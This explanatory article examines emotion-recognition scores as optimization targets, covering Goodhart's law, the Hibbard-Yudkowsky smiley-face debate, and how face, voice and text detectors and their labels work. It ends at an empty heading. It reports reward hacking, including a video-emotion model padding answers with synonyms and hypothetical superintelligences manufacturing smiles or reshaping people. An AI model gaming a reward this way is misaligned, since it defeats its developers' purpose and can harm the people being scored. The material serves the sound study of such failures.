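# Detected human emotion as an optimization target in deployed products

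## What does it mean to optimize for a detected emotion?

Emotion recognition software estimates what a person feels from a recording of their face or voice, or from a piece of text. A researcher might use the estimate only to record how an audience reacted, but it can also serve as a goal. An advertiser keeps the cut of a commercial that drew the most smiles. A call centre pays its agents partly on how cheerful their calls sound, a car sounds an alarm until the driver looks back at the road, and a developer trains a program to produce whatever users react well to. In each case, a person or program benefits from changing the estimate, which can change even when the feeling doesn't.

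Digital Watch's *Researchers demonstrate AI systems can learn from implicit human feedback* describes an experiment that used detected emotion to train an AI drawing system. Researchers recorded people's faces as they looked at the system's drawings, and a facial-expression network estimated their amusement, contentment, concentration and sadness from the recordings. The researchers reported that training the system on these estimates significantly improved its performance.

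The *state* is what a viewer felt on seeing a drawing, whether or not it showed. For a driver, it is how alert he or she is. The *signal* is the visible sign that a camera can pick up, such as a smile or a furrowed brow. The *detector* is the network that analyzes faces, and its output, such as "amusement, 0.8", is the *emotion score*. The score became a *target* when the researchers began to train the drawing system on it. From then on, a wrong score pushed the drawings in a wrong direction, rather than just being a wrong entry in a table.

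The score is a *proxy*, a quantity used in place of the emotional state, which nobody in this chain measures directly. Its *validity* is how well it reflects that state.

### Four ways a score becomes a target

The simplest way to optimize for a detected emotion is to choose between versions. A studio tests several cuts of an advertisement, scores the audience's facial expressions and runs the cut with the highest score. This changes the advertisements even if viewers don't adapt, because the studio drops low-scoring cuts and editors learn over time what scores well.

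Workers adapt when their pay or rank depends on an emotion score. A call-centre agent whose bonus depends on a *sentiment score*, a rating of how positive speech or text is, soon learns roughly what raises it. Treating callers better may raise it, but so may saying "wonderful" more often, which takes less effort.

*Driver monitoring* uses an alarm, which works faster. A camera tracks the driver's gaze, eyelids and head position for signs of drowsiness or distraction, and the car beeps until the reading changes. The driver adapts by learning to do whatever stops the beeping, which may be paying attention to the road or just looking at it while thinking about something else.

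In the drawing experiment, the program itself adapts. The standard method for training a program on a score is *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the program to make a number, the *reward*, as large as possible. The program produces many outputs, and the kinds that score well become more frequent, so it needs no concept of feelings or cheating. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a typical pattern. Early in training, a high proxy reward goes with real quality. Later, the program produces outputs unlike those the developers used to build the reward, and the scores of these outputs depend mostly on superficial features that used to accompany quality. *Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

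How strongly a score is optimized depends largely on who or what is adapting to it. An advertiser compares a handful of cuts of an ad. A training run can compare millions of outputs and may exploit quirks of the detector that no editor would have thought of. A call-centre agent has few tries but knows what the score is for and can deliberately game it.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular wording, by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

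A small example shows how this can happen without any cheating. Suppose that the score is the sum of the state and everything else that moves the reading:

score = state + other causes

A studio tests three versions of an advertisement. The emotion detected in viewers' faces might have causes other than what they feel, such as a startling gag that changes their expressions without affecting them emotionally, flattering light, or politeness.

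| Version | State | Other causes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Picking by score selects B, which does nothing for the audience. C, the version people enjoyed most, scores lowest. The detector works, in that its score does reflect the audience's emotional state. But other things also affect the score, so searching for the highest score partly selects for them.

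The studio's detector could pass a test showing that its scores correlate strongly with what viewers feel across ordinary advertisements, and B could still win. Suppose that in these advertisements the state varies with a standard deviation of 2, and the other causes vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between state and score is then about 0.89, which most people would call excellent. If the other causes follow a bell curve, a version like B, whose other causes add 5, lies five standard deviations out and would almost never appear in the test sample, but it does appear once editors start looking for anything that raises the score.

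*Embedded Agency* (2019), following a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, calls this kind of breakdown *extremal*, because optimization pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer holds. The milder *regressional* kind needs only an imperfect correlation, because the top scorers then owe part of their position to luck. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the other two kinds in the classification. In the *causal* kind, the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it, so changing the proxy may not change the goal. Smiles are a likely example, since amusement makes people smile, but a producer who gets smiles some other way does not also get amusement. The *adversarial* kind is deliberate gaming, as with the call-centre agent.

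The expected damage depends on how the errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same sum as in the table, with a measure M equal to a goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and ask whether M still tracks G among the highest values of M. They mostly assume that G and ξ are independent. If ξ has a heavy tail, meaning that it is usually small but occasionally enormous, even a high correlation between M and G gives little protection. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options can already be counterproductive. At 0.99, the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995.

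Errors that follow a bell curve do far less harm. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough rule, the measure keeps a useful correlation with the goal as long as the fraction of options selected stays above exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² is the variance of the errors divided by the variance of the goal. That threshold is about the top 12% for a correlation of 0.9, and about one option in fifty billion for 0.99. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove that when bell-curve errors have a smaller variance than the goal, the expected goal keeps rising with the measure even as the correlation among the top options fades to nothing. In this case, which they call benign, each extra point on the measure at the high end still raises the expected goal by about 0.81 points if the errors are independent and the overall correlation is 0.9.

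In their weak case, the goal stops rising before it reaches its maximum, and in the strong case it falls to its minimum. In their example of the strong case, the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest. Call-centre agents would come close to this if they put on the most cheer in exactly the calls where the customer's problem goes unsolved.

So an emotion score won't necessarily fail once someone optimizes it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same reservation and concludes that designers have to validate a proxy under the pressures it will face in use. Neither of the two mathematical papers measured an emotion detector. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for studies of how common heavy tails are in real applications. Until someone does such a study for smile or sentiment scores, a correlation of 0.9 in a validation study is compatible with both the benign case and the bad ones.

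### Three failures

A rising score that does a person no good can come about in three quite different ways, and they call for different repairs.

The detector may mistakenly detect a smile in a shadow or a printed face, or classify sarcasm as praise. The score then rises even though the person neither smiled nor praised anything. A better detector makes fewer of these errors.

A person can also show the sign of an emotion without feeling it. An agent may speak warmly without feeling warm, or a viewer may smile out of politeness. A better smile detector does not help, because the viewer did smile. Fixing the problem requires other evidence about the person's state, such as what they say when asked or what they do afterwards. Both this case and the fooled detector count as *eliciting the signal*, which means raising the signal or the score without a matching change in the state.

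The remaining possibility is that the person's emotional state does change but they are no better off. Someone whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision may feel wonderful, and a perfect detector would correctly give a high score. Better measurement will not fix this, because the problem is the choice of goal.

### Hibbard's proposal and the smiley faces

All three came up in a dispute that began with a 2001 proposal about machines much more powerful than any product on sale. In the magazine column *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin asked how people could stay safe alongside machines far cleverer than themselves. He had no faith in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which he considered ambiguous, and he worried about a superintelligent lawyer hunting for loopholes. He wanted to give the machines values that would guide their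 learning. Builders would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. Hibbard himself saw a danger that a machine maximizing average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people.

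Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used the passage as an example of technical failure in a book chapter he circulated in draft in 2006. He argued that a network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones might put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a human smile. If a superintelligence took its reward from that network, he asked, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?" He compared the case to a story about an army network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks, though he could not trace the story to a source. In the story, all the tank photographs were taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise clouds.

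Hibbard thought this was absurd. In an email of 5 June 2006, he objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes faces better than humans do and wouldn't be fooled by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) argued that Yudkowsky's scenario contradicts itself because the machine is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

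Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy, and that what matters is whether the machine sorts them into "plus" and "minus" the way its builders hope (email of 12 June 2006). The training examples cannot settle that, because many different rules fit the same examples and disagree about new ones. The missing examples would also come too late, because a young machine cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for making them. By the time it can, Yudkowsky wrote, the number of smileys would far outweigh people's frowns (email of 6 June 2006).

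The contradiction Hibbard saw largely disappears once the recogniser is separated from the rest of the machine's intelligence. In the 2001 design, the recogniser comes first and stays fixed while the intelligence grows around it, so the machine could distinguish a smiley from a happy person and still collect reward for making a smiley. But Yudkowsky showed only that the examples are consistent with a bad rule, not that a well-trained recogniser would learn one. Hibbard had a fair reply, which was that people agree very widely on what counts as a human being. In his email of 15 June 2006, he argued that a sufficiently intelligent learner would come to share that consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. He had already replaced the fixed recogniser in 2004 with a design in which the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, with human agreement as the reward for getting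 it right. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the target from smiles to expressions of agreement, which a machine could also manufacture.

In his 2008 essay *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky set aside the objection that the detector can be fooled and granted Hibbard one that accepts every expression Hibbard would call a smile and nothing else. He argued that the machine would behave well only while pleasing people was its sole means of getting smiles. Once it had other means, it would wire a human face into a permanent smile and start making copies, which the detector would correctly classify as smiles even though there was no happiness behind them.

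Hibbard never accepted the smiley argument, but he came to think his proposal was wrong for a different reason, which he explains in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012). By 2008 he had refined the goal from visible happiness to "long-term life satisfaction", and he later saw that a machine rewarded for that would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. Those people would really be satisfied, and the machine would have detected their satisfaction correctly. Hibbard wrote that admitting this error made the argument about smiley faces moot.

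## How does software turn a face, a voice or a text into an emotion score?

An emotion detector works in stages, each of which reduces the data further. For example, a detector may convert a minute of video into a set of moving points, then a list of muscle movements, then a number. The stages differ for faces, voices and text, but most detectors depend on thousands of examples that people have already labelled.

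### Faces

When a webcam records a viewer watching an advertisement, a program finds the face in each frame and draws a box around it. The program then discards everything outside the box, including the viewer's hands and a friend nearby who has just made a joke.

The software then places *landmarks*, points at fixed spots such as the corners of the mouth, the edges of the eyelids and the ends of the eyebrows. It uses them to rotate and rescale the image of the face, so it can compare a tilted or distant face with any other. Driver-monitoring systems can use the points around the eyes to measure how far the lids have closed.

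*Action units* come next. They are the numbered muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin around the eyes, and 4 lowers the brows. Human coders can score these movements frame by frame in a video, and a network can learn to reproduce their scores. An action unit describes only a movement, so a strong 12 shows that the lip corners went up but not why.

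The software assigns an emotion only when it maps facial movements to labels. Under a simple rule, action units 6 and 12 together count as joy. Other systems learn the mapping from labelled faces, and some skip action units and go straight from the image to the label. The output can be a category or a position on two scales, *valence* (negative to positive) and *arousal* (calm to active). Fury and delight are both high in arousal but at opposite ends of the valence scale.

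In 2014, MIT News described a commercial system of this kind, Affdex, from the MIT spinout Affectiva. It mainly tracked the eyes, eyebrows and mouth of people watching advertisements at their own computers, and inferred enjoyment, surprise, anger, disgust or confusion. The company treated a furrowed brow as a possible sign of confusion, and a smirk while information was on the screen as a possible sign of doubt. Its co-founder Rana el Kaliouby had begun in the early 2000s with about 100 facial expressions, which were so exaggerated that her software could not recognise mild surprise. By 2014 Affectiva had about 1.7 million.

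Finally, the software averages the scores over viewers, sometimes hundreds of them. An average joy score of 0.3 at a given moment might mean that everyone smiled faintly, or that three in ten people laughed and the rest showed no expression. Affdex kept a moment-by-moment record, so an editor could see when viewers smiled. A single score for the whole advertisement loses that timing as well.

### Voices

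Traditional software scores a voice by measuring its pitch (how fast the vocal folds vibrate), loudness, pace in words per minute, and pauses. It calculates the average and spread of each over a few seconds of speech, and a classifier turns these figures into a label. These measurements indicate arousal better than valence, since people tend to talk fast and loud both when thrilled and when furious.

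Most current detectors learn their own features instead. Developers first train a large network on unlabelled speech, for example by hiding short stretches of sound and having the network fill them in. They then *fine-tune* it, meaning they continue training it on clips with emotion labels. Busso, Lotfian and colleagues (2025) did this in *The MSP-Podcast Corpus* with three networks of about 310 million adjustable numbers each. The learned features capture far more than pitch and pace do, but nobody can easily check which of them led the network to classify a clip as angry.

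Reddy Naini, Goncalves and colleagues organised a competition on recognising emotion in spontaneous speech and found that combining audio models with text models, which analyse the words, helped (*The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions*, 2025).

### Text

The simplest text detector uses a word list. It might score "wonderful" as +3 and "terrible" as −3, then add up the values in a message. Anyone can see how it reached its score, but it will probably get "not exactly wonderful" wrong, and it misses anger expressed in ordinary words.

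A classifier learns from labelled texts which combinations of words go with which emotions. GoEmotions is a widely used collection of labelled Reddit comments. According to *SHALA-LLM* (2026), three raters labelled each comment, and two more were added if no two of the first three agreed on any emotion.

A developer can ask a language model to name the emotion in a text. In *Switchboard-Affect*, Romana, Narain and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o transcripts of telephone conversations and told it to name the speaker's main emotion in one word from a list of eight. They wanted to know how much of the emotion that human raters had perceived in the audio was also in the words. The words often conveyed little of it. On segments that raters had labelled angry, the model's average probability for anger was 0.30. The corresponding figures were 0.17 for happiness and 0.59 for fear.

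Language models can also label emotions without a fixed list. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a system to watch a video and name the emotions in it in its own words, rather than choose among anger, disgust, happiness, sadness, fear and surprise. They scored its answers with emotion wheels, diagrams that group related words, so that synonyms of the right answer also counted. The scoring rule did not penalize extra synonyms, and each additional word was another chance of a match. When the researchers trained the system to maximize the score, it began to produce long lists of emotions, a form of reward hacking within the detector itself. A penalty on long answers stopped this and lowered the score by less than one point.

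### One call, from audio to a single number

Suppose a customer calls about a late refund, and the company scores its calls from transcripts. The software splits the recording into turns, each with one speaker, and transcribes them. It then gives each customer turn a sentiment score between −1 and +1 and averages those scores to get the call's score.

| Customer's turn | How it sounds | Score from the transcript |
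|---|---|---|
| "I was promised this refund in March." | Tired | −0.4 |
| "Great, so that's another two weeks." | Sarcastic | +0.6 |
| "Fine." | Clipped | +0.2 |
| "Thank you, you've been very helpful." | Flat | +0.8 |

The call scores +0.3, which looks like a mildly pleasant conversation.

Splitting the audio into turns has already removed the six seconds of silence after the agent said "two weeks", because the silence isn't part of anyone's turn. Some pipelines would also remove "Fine." When Busso and colleagues built their collection of podcast speech, they dropped every turn shorter than 2.75 seconds or with fewer than five words, because a rater needs some context to judge an emotion.

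The transcript then omits the tone of voice, which conveyed the sarcasm. If the second turn had scored −0.6 instead of +0.6, the call's score would have been zero. Averaging also discards the order of the turns, so a customer who starts out annoyed and ends up grateful gets the same score as one who goes from grateful to annoyed, though a manager would surely want to tell them apart. The refund the customer called about does not affect the score.

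### Where the labels come from

A network can learn what anger looks or sounds like only from examples that someone has marked as angry. One way to get them is to hire actors. *EMO-Debias* (2025) reports that for the CREMA-D collection, 91 actors delivered 12 sentences in six emotions, and at least seven raters judged each clip. The other way is to ask listeners what they perceive in existing recordings.

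*VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) lists the source of the labels for 35 collections of emotional speech. In 24 of them, the labels record only the emotion the speaker meant to express, usually as instructed. In nine, they record only what listeners perceived, and two collections have both kinds. None uses speakers' own reports of what they felt. A score of "anger, 0.8" from a detector trained on listeners' labels is therefore best understood as a prediction that listeners would call the clip angry, though they could be wrong about what the speaker felt.

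Listeners often disagree about which emotion they hear. For each of the 267,905 speaking turns in the podcast collection, at least five raters chose a main emotion and rated valence and arousal from 1 to 7. The emotion chosen most often became the label, and the valence and arousal scores were the averages of the ratings. For 18% of the turns, no single emotion was chosen most often. Busso and colleagues measured agreement on the main emotion at 0.41, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which they consider high for natural speech. Romana and colleagues had six raters grade each of 10,000 segments of telephone conversation, and agreement on the main emotion was only 0.25.

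The labels also depend on how researchers manage the raters. Most of the podcast labels came from student workers, who received weekly reports on how well they agreed with one another. Those who fell below a threshold had to grade selected clips again, and then saw their colleagues' choices. This makes labels more consistent, though not necessarily more accurate. In the telephone study, raters first worked through a guide that described angry voices as harsh, sharp or terse, and surprise as a sudden increase in pitch. A detector trained on such labels would partly learn the guide's descriptions. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) shows that the order of the clips also matters, because the emotion in the clips a rater has just heard influences the next label.

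Developers can make some use of raters' disagreement by training on all the votes instead of only the most common label. If two raters chose happiness and one chose neutral, the network learns to predict that split. In *MEDUSA* (Chatzichristodoulou, Kosmopoulou and colleagues, 2025), going back to single labels lowered the models' scores by about 8% on average, more than removing any other component tested.

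### How well current systems do

Researchers usually report *macro-F1*, which is built from a score for each emotion. The score for anger, for example, combines how often the clips that the detector classified as angry had that label with the share of all angry-labeled clips that it found. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. A perfect score of 1 means the detector matched every label, and the labels record what the actors intended or the raters chose.

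Software recognizes emotion much more easily in acted speech than in natural speech. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, an open model that takes in sound and answers in text, it reached an average macro-F1 of 0.66 on acted collections and 0.40 on natural ones. Without fine-tuning, the results depended heavily on the wording of the request. On the CREMA-D recordings, the model scored 0.66 when they asked for the emotion directly and 0.20 when they asked it to transcribe the speech first. The actors all speak the same sentences, so the transcript contains no information about the emotion, and producing it seems to have made the model rely less on the sound. Qwen2-Audio is small by the standards of 2026, and Zhang and colleagues note that larger models may handle combined instructions better.

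Reddy Naini and colleagues report that 93 teams entered the Interspeech competition. Chatzichristodoulou and colleagues won the part on emotion categories with a combination of 14 models that assigned the correct one of eight emotions to 43% of the clips. Random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time, because the organisers balanced the test set across the emotions. They also left out clips on which the raters had not agreed.

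Emotions are less evenly distributed in real conversations. Busso and colleagues built another test set by keeping every usable turn from 117 podcasts, rather than searching for emotional ones. Their best model's macro-F1 fell from 0.36 on the balanced set to 0.21 on this one. Nearly half of the turns were neutral, and raters agreed less about them, so part of the drop may come from the labels. On the telephone conversations, Romana and colleagues found that existing detectors did especially badly on anger, which is probably the emotion a call centre would most want to detect.

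Models that take in audio directly can still miss the tone that a transcript loses. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight of these models. They wrote 353 questions, each in a neutral and a frustrated wording, and had a speech synthesizer read each version in a neutral and a frustrated voice. They told the models to ignore the content and label the voice as neutral or frustrated. When the words were neutral, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the frustrated voices as frustrated.

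The frustration was mild, but people could detect it. Ten listeners judged excerpts from 50 of the questions and were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They labelled 56% of the frustrated voices and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated. All eight models performed at chance on the same excerpts.

The models did respond to stronger emotion. Seven of the eight each labeled 73% to 100% of recordings of actors expressing strong anger as "frustrated". But these recordings used human voices and the mild ones used synthetic voices, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the strength of the emotion. The words also had a large effect. When a neutral voice read the frustrated wording, the models labeled 40% to 75% of clips "frustrated", even though they were instructed to judge only the voice.

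The researchers could inspect the internal workings of two of the models, and both contained some of the missing information. Using the early audio processing, a simple classifier could tell the frustrated voice from the neutral one with an accuracy of 0.67 and 0.69, where 0.5 is chance. By the time the models produced their answer, accuracy had fallen to 0.61 in one and to chance in the other. Better training might therefore bring the tone through to the answer.

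Specialised detectors also performed poorly. Luo and colleagues ran the clips through emotion2vec+, a speech-emotion network, and its top label was "neutral" for 82% of the frustrated voices. A company can cancel out many random errors by averaging scores over thousands of calls, but not this error, because the detector repeatedly labels mild frustration as neutral.

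## Do the scores show what people feel?

A detector can reproduce its labels perfectly and still be wrong about what a person feels, because the labels mostly record what an actor meant to show or what raters thought they saw. It can be right about feelings only to the extent that people's faces, voices and words reveal them. Psychologists have studied this most closely for faces and still disagree about what the results mean.

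### From a smile back to a feeling

An emotion detector that labels smiling people as happy relies on smiling people usually being happy. That doesn't follow from the fact that happy people often smile, just as most four-legged animals are not dogs even though nearly all dogs have four legs. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call the step from a face to a feeling a *reverse inference*. They reviewed the research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise to see whether it justifies that step.

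Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for judging whether a facial expression reveals an emotion. For a scowl to reveal anger, people must scowl often when they are angry (*reliability*) and seldom for other reasons, such as confusion or indigestion (*specificity*). Both patterns must hold across studies, situations and cultures (*generalizability*). There must also be independent evidence that the people who scowled were angry (*validity*). Following earlier researchers, the team counted a rate of 70% to 90% as strong support, 40% to 69% as moderate and 20% to 39% as weak.

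The reviewed experiments mostly follow one of two designs. In production studies, researchers try to cause an emotion, for instance with a film clip, then record participants' facial movements and usually ask them how they feel. In perception studies, researchers show people faces and ask which emotion they see. Only production studies can test whether people's faces show what they feel.

### How often feelings show

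People scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, Barrett said when the Association for Psychological Science announced the review. The rest of the time they may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp. They also scowl when they are not angry, for example while concentrating. There is no good estimate of how often that happens, because most studies do not report it.

The other emotions are no easier to see. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, with a range of 11% to 35% for single emotions. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), a later analysis, reported an average co-occurrence of emotion and expression of 0.13 when counting only complete expressions, and 0.23 when including partial ones. The intensity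 of the reported emotion had an average correlation of 0.30 with the intensity of the expression. Durán and Fernández-Dols concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur together with their expected expressions.

*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to that analysis, draws the opposite conclusion from the same data. It estimates that the link between emotion and expression is 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects reported by earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology.

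Both sides have a point, because they judge the number by different standards. A correlation of 0.30 is large for a psychologist who wants to know whether feelings and facial expressions are related at all, but small for a program that has to judge one viewer. Suppose two people watch the same clip, and the strengths of feelings and expressions both follow bell curves. At that correlation, the person with the stronger expression also has the stronger feeling about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

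The missing figures on specificity matter just as much, and the available evidence looks discouraging. Face software commonly counts a smile with raised cheeks (a *Duchenne smile*) as joy, and many psychologists have taken it for a sign of real happiness. Barrett and colleagues cite experiments in which people produced it on purpose when they weren't happy. They also describe two field studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, in which only 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 winners made a Duchenne smile. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighter's reported happiness did.

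Even small children smile for other people when they are disappointed. In a 1980s experiment, preschoolers opened a beautifully wrapped reward and found something like cheap, broken sunglasses. They smiled and thanked the adult who had given it to them, but their shoulders slumped.

All these studies depend on knowing what a person feels, and no instrument can establish that. Skin conductance, for example, may rise, fall or stay the same when someone is angry. Researchers therefore ask participants how they feel, or assume that a film clip had its intended effect. Barrett and colleagues write that studies almost never address validity in the strict sense.

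Errors in what participants report also count against the sceptics, because they would make the measured link between facial expressions and feelings look weaker than it is. If reports correlated with actual feelings at only 0.7, and the errors were unrelated to facial expressions, a measured correlation of 0.30 would correspond to a true one of about 0.43. Even a correlation of 0.43 would leave a lot of room for error in judging what any one person feels.

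### What other people see

Perception studies give much higher numbers. *Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) cites a large meta-analysis in which participants chose the expected emotion for a face about 85% of the time in Western countries and 72% of the time in cultures less similar to the United States.

But 95% of those studies had participants choose from a short list of emotions. Someone who must pick anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise cannot say that the man in the picture seems to have a stomach ache. When people can answer freely, they may see sadness, concentration, hunger or a wish to be left alone in the same scowl. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea consistently see a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers usually label as fear.

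Context also changes how people interpret a face. Barrett shows a close-up of a woman who seems to be screaming in terror. She is the tennis player Serena Williams celebrating her victory over her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open, and the full photograph makes the celebration clear. Face software crops out this context before it analyzes the face.

In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021), Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues tested how people express emotions and how others interpret them. They used 604 photographs from two books for which the photographer Howard Schatz gave well-known actors detailed situations to perform. One actor played a biker who comes out of a bar just as a man in a Porsche backs into his Harley.

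The researchers had 839 people rate the written situations, without the photographs, for how strongly each evoked 13 emotions. Three trained coders recorded the facial movements, called action units, in every photograph by hand, because the researchers found that the available software systematically miscoded some of them. The researchers then compared each face with the textbook expression for the emotion that the situation evoked. To score the match, they doubled the number of action units the two had in common and divided by the sum of the number in each. One common version of the anger expression consists of units 4, 5, 7 and 23, so an actor who showed 4, 5, 7 and 25 would score 6/8, or 0.75.

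Only fear, happiness and surprise reached even moderate reliability and specificity. Anger did not, although it had the most photographs (128). The researchers also used a program to group the situations by their emotional ratings, and chose the grouping in which the faces within each group were most alike. In one group, the faces shared raised cheeks and a smile, and the situations evoked happiness, interest, pride and surprise. A detector that maps this pattern to joy would have labeled all four emotions as joy.

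Other participants rated the photographs either alone or together with the situation, and the situation changed which emotions they saw.

The actors were performing, so the study cannot show what faces people make when they are really angry. A photographer making an art book might also prefer unusual faces to textbook ones. And a still picture loses the movement that could have distinguished a proud smile from a surprised one. But the results count against the idea that people expert in showing emotion all make the same face for a given emotion.

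### The case for richer expressions

The low figures for scowls and smiles measure how often people make one of six standard faces. If people express anger in a dozen other recognisable ways, the standard scowl will be rare even though their faces still convey a lot. The psychologists Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner took roughly this position in a commentary on the 2019 review. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they argued that expressions are meaningful even though they don't match six emotions one to one. They wanted researchers to measure head and body movements and the voice along with the face, to capture expressions such as an embarrassed smile.

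This objection is serious, especially for software. A network trained on examples can learn whatever patterns go with people's reports of anger, so it doesn't need to rely on the textbook scowl.

Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, tested the idea on a far larger scale than earlier researchers had. They showed people 2,185 short videos of subjects such as births, funerals, accidents, practical jokes and pets, and collected 45,231 webcam recordings of their reactions. After each video, viewers chose from 34 emotions and rated how intensely they had felt them from 1 to 100. Human raters and a neural network described the faces, and the researchers trained simple statistical models to predict the reported feelings from these descriptions.

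The models predicted the average feeling of people who watched a video well from their average expression, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. They could distinguish at least 12 kinds of feeling, twice as many as the traditional six. Their predictions were only modestly accurate when based on one person's face.

Averages track feelings much better because individual quirks cancel out. Suppose that everyone who watches a video feels the same and that each face correlates with that feeling at only 0.30, the figure from the meta-analysis. If the viewers' errors are independent, the average face of 19 viewers will correlate with the feeling at 0.81. This is only a rough guide, since real viewers do not all feel the same, but it shows that the weak link Durán and Fernández-Dols found for individuals is compatible with the strong one Cowen and colleagues found for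 averages.

The researchers got these strong results after telling participants to use their faces expressively, so that others could understand their feelings. They added this instruction because people in trial runs said they had suppressed their reactions. Someone watching an advertisement at home gets no such instruction and may barely change expression. The Japanese sample was also small: 61 people, who each watched about 274 videos. Several of the researchers worked at Google or at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion recognition software.

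*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* supports the claim that expressions carry many meanings. It distinguishes 28 kinds of facial expression, 21 of which had a very similar meaning for people in different cultures. Those 21 include boredom, concentration, pain and triumph, which a detector with six labels would have to classify as something else. But the study concerns what people see in faces. Viewers from Japan and Brazil could agree that a woman looks triumphant when she is only relieved that the match is over.

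Researchers disagree about how many distinct emotions there are. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* takes as an example an earlier study by Cowen and Keltner, which used the same 2,185 videos. Cowen and Keltner started with a list of 34 emotions, searched for videos to match it, and then asked participants to choose among the words on the list. The paper argues that different methods can lead to widely different numbers of emotions, and mentions a suggestion by Barrett and colleagues that the statistical method favoured the categories the researchers had started with. This dispute matters more for whether faces distinguish 12 feelings or fewer than for whether the average facial expression tracks the average reported feeling.

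A longer list of expressions won't help detect every emotion, either. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* lists jealousy, envy, regret and schadenfreude as emotions that appear to have no distinctive facial expression.

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Barrett and colleagues think facial movements have meaning, but that it depends heavily on the person and the situation. They recommend recording many signals, including posture, voice and heart activity, from the same person across many situations, and learning how that person expresses emotion. Few products that score a stranger's face through a webcam do anything like this.

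### How commercial detectors compare

Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020), in *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers*, ran products from Affectiva, Microsoft and six other companies on the same 937 videos. In about half of them, people posed one of the six standard emotions. In the rest, students reacted to scenes from films and television. Fourteen human observers also labelled all the videos.

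The observers chose the expected label for 72% of the videos. The best product, Emotient's Facet, did so for 62%, Affectiva's Affdex for 50%, and the worst product for 48%. Most of the products did worse on spontaneous reactions than on posed ones. The tested versions date from 2020 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe what companies sell in 2026, but the design of the test still shows what such a percentage can mean.

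The collection's creators labeled the emotions in the spontaneous videos by their own judgment, without asking the students what they felt, so a correct answer meant that the software agreed with the creators. These videos included 196 of happiness and only three of anger. A program that always answered "happiness" would have been right on 42% of them, and three clips are too few to show whether a product can detect anger.

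Detectors can also fail on faint expressions that people usually recognise. Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier test of CERT, a forerunner of Facet, which recognised 89% of intense, stereotypical expressions and 21% of subtle ones. Human observers recognised 88% and 79%. This matters for advertising research because most people who watch a commercial alone don't smile broadly.

Software that is accurate overall can still be much less accurate for some groups of people. Most of the people in Dupré and colleagues' videos were white. The oldest was 45, and those in the spontaneous videos were all between 18 and 25. The results are therefore little evidence of how the products perform on a 70-year-old or on people with darker skin. Even if the software measures every movement correctly, its scores can mislead because people differ in how they express feelings. Cowen and colleagues found that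 people in Japan and in Western countries made many of the same facial movements for similar feelings, but at different intensities. A detector that labels a smile as joy only above a fixed intensity would therefore give the two audiences different scores for the same enjoyment.

### Why most alarms can be false

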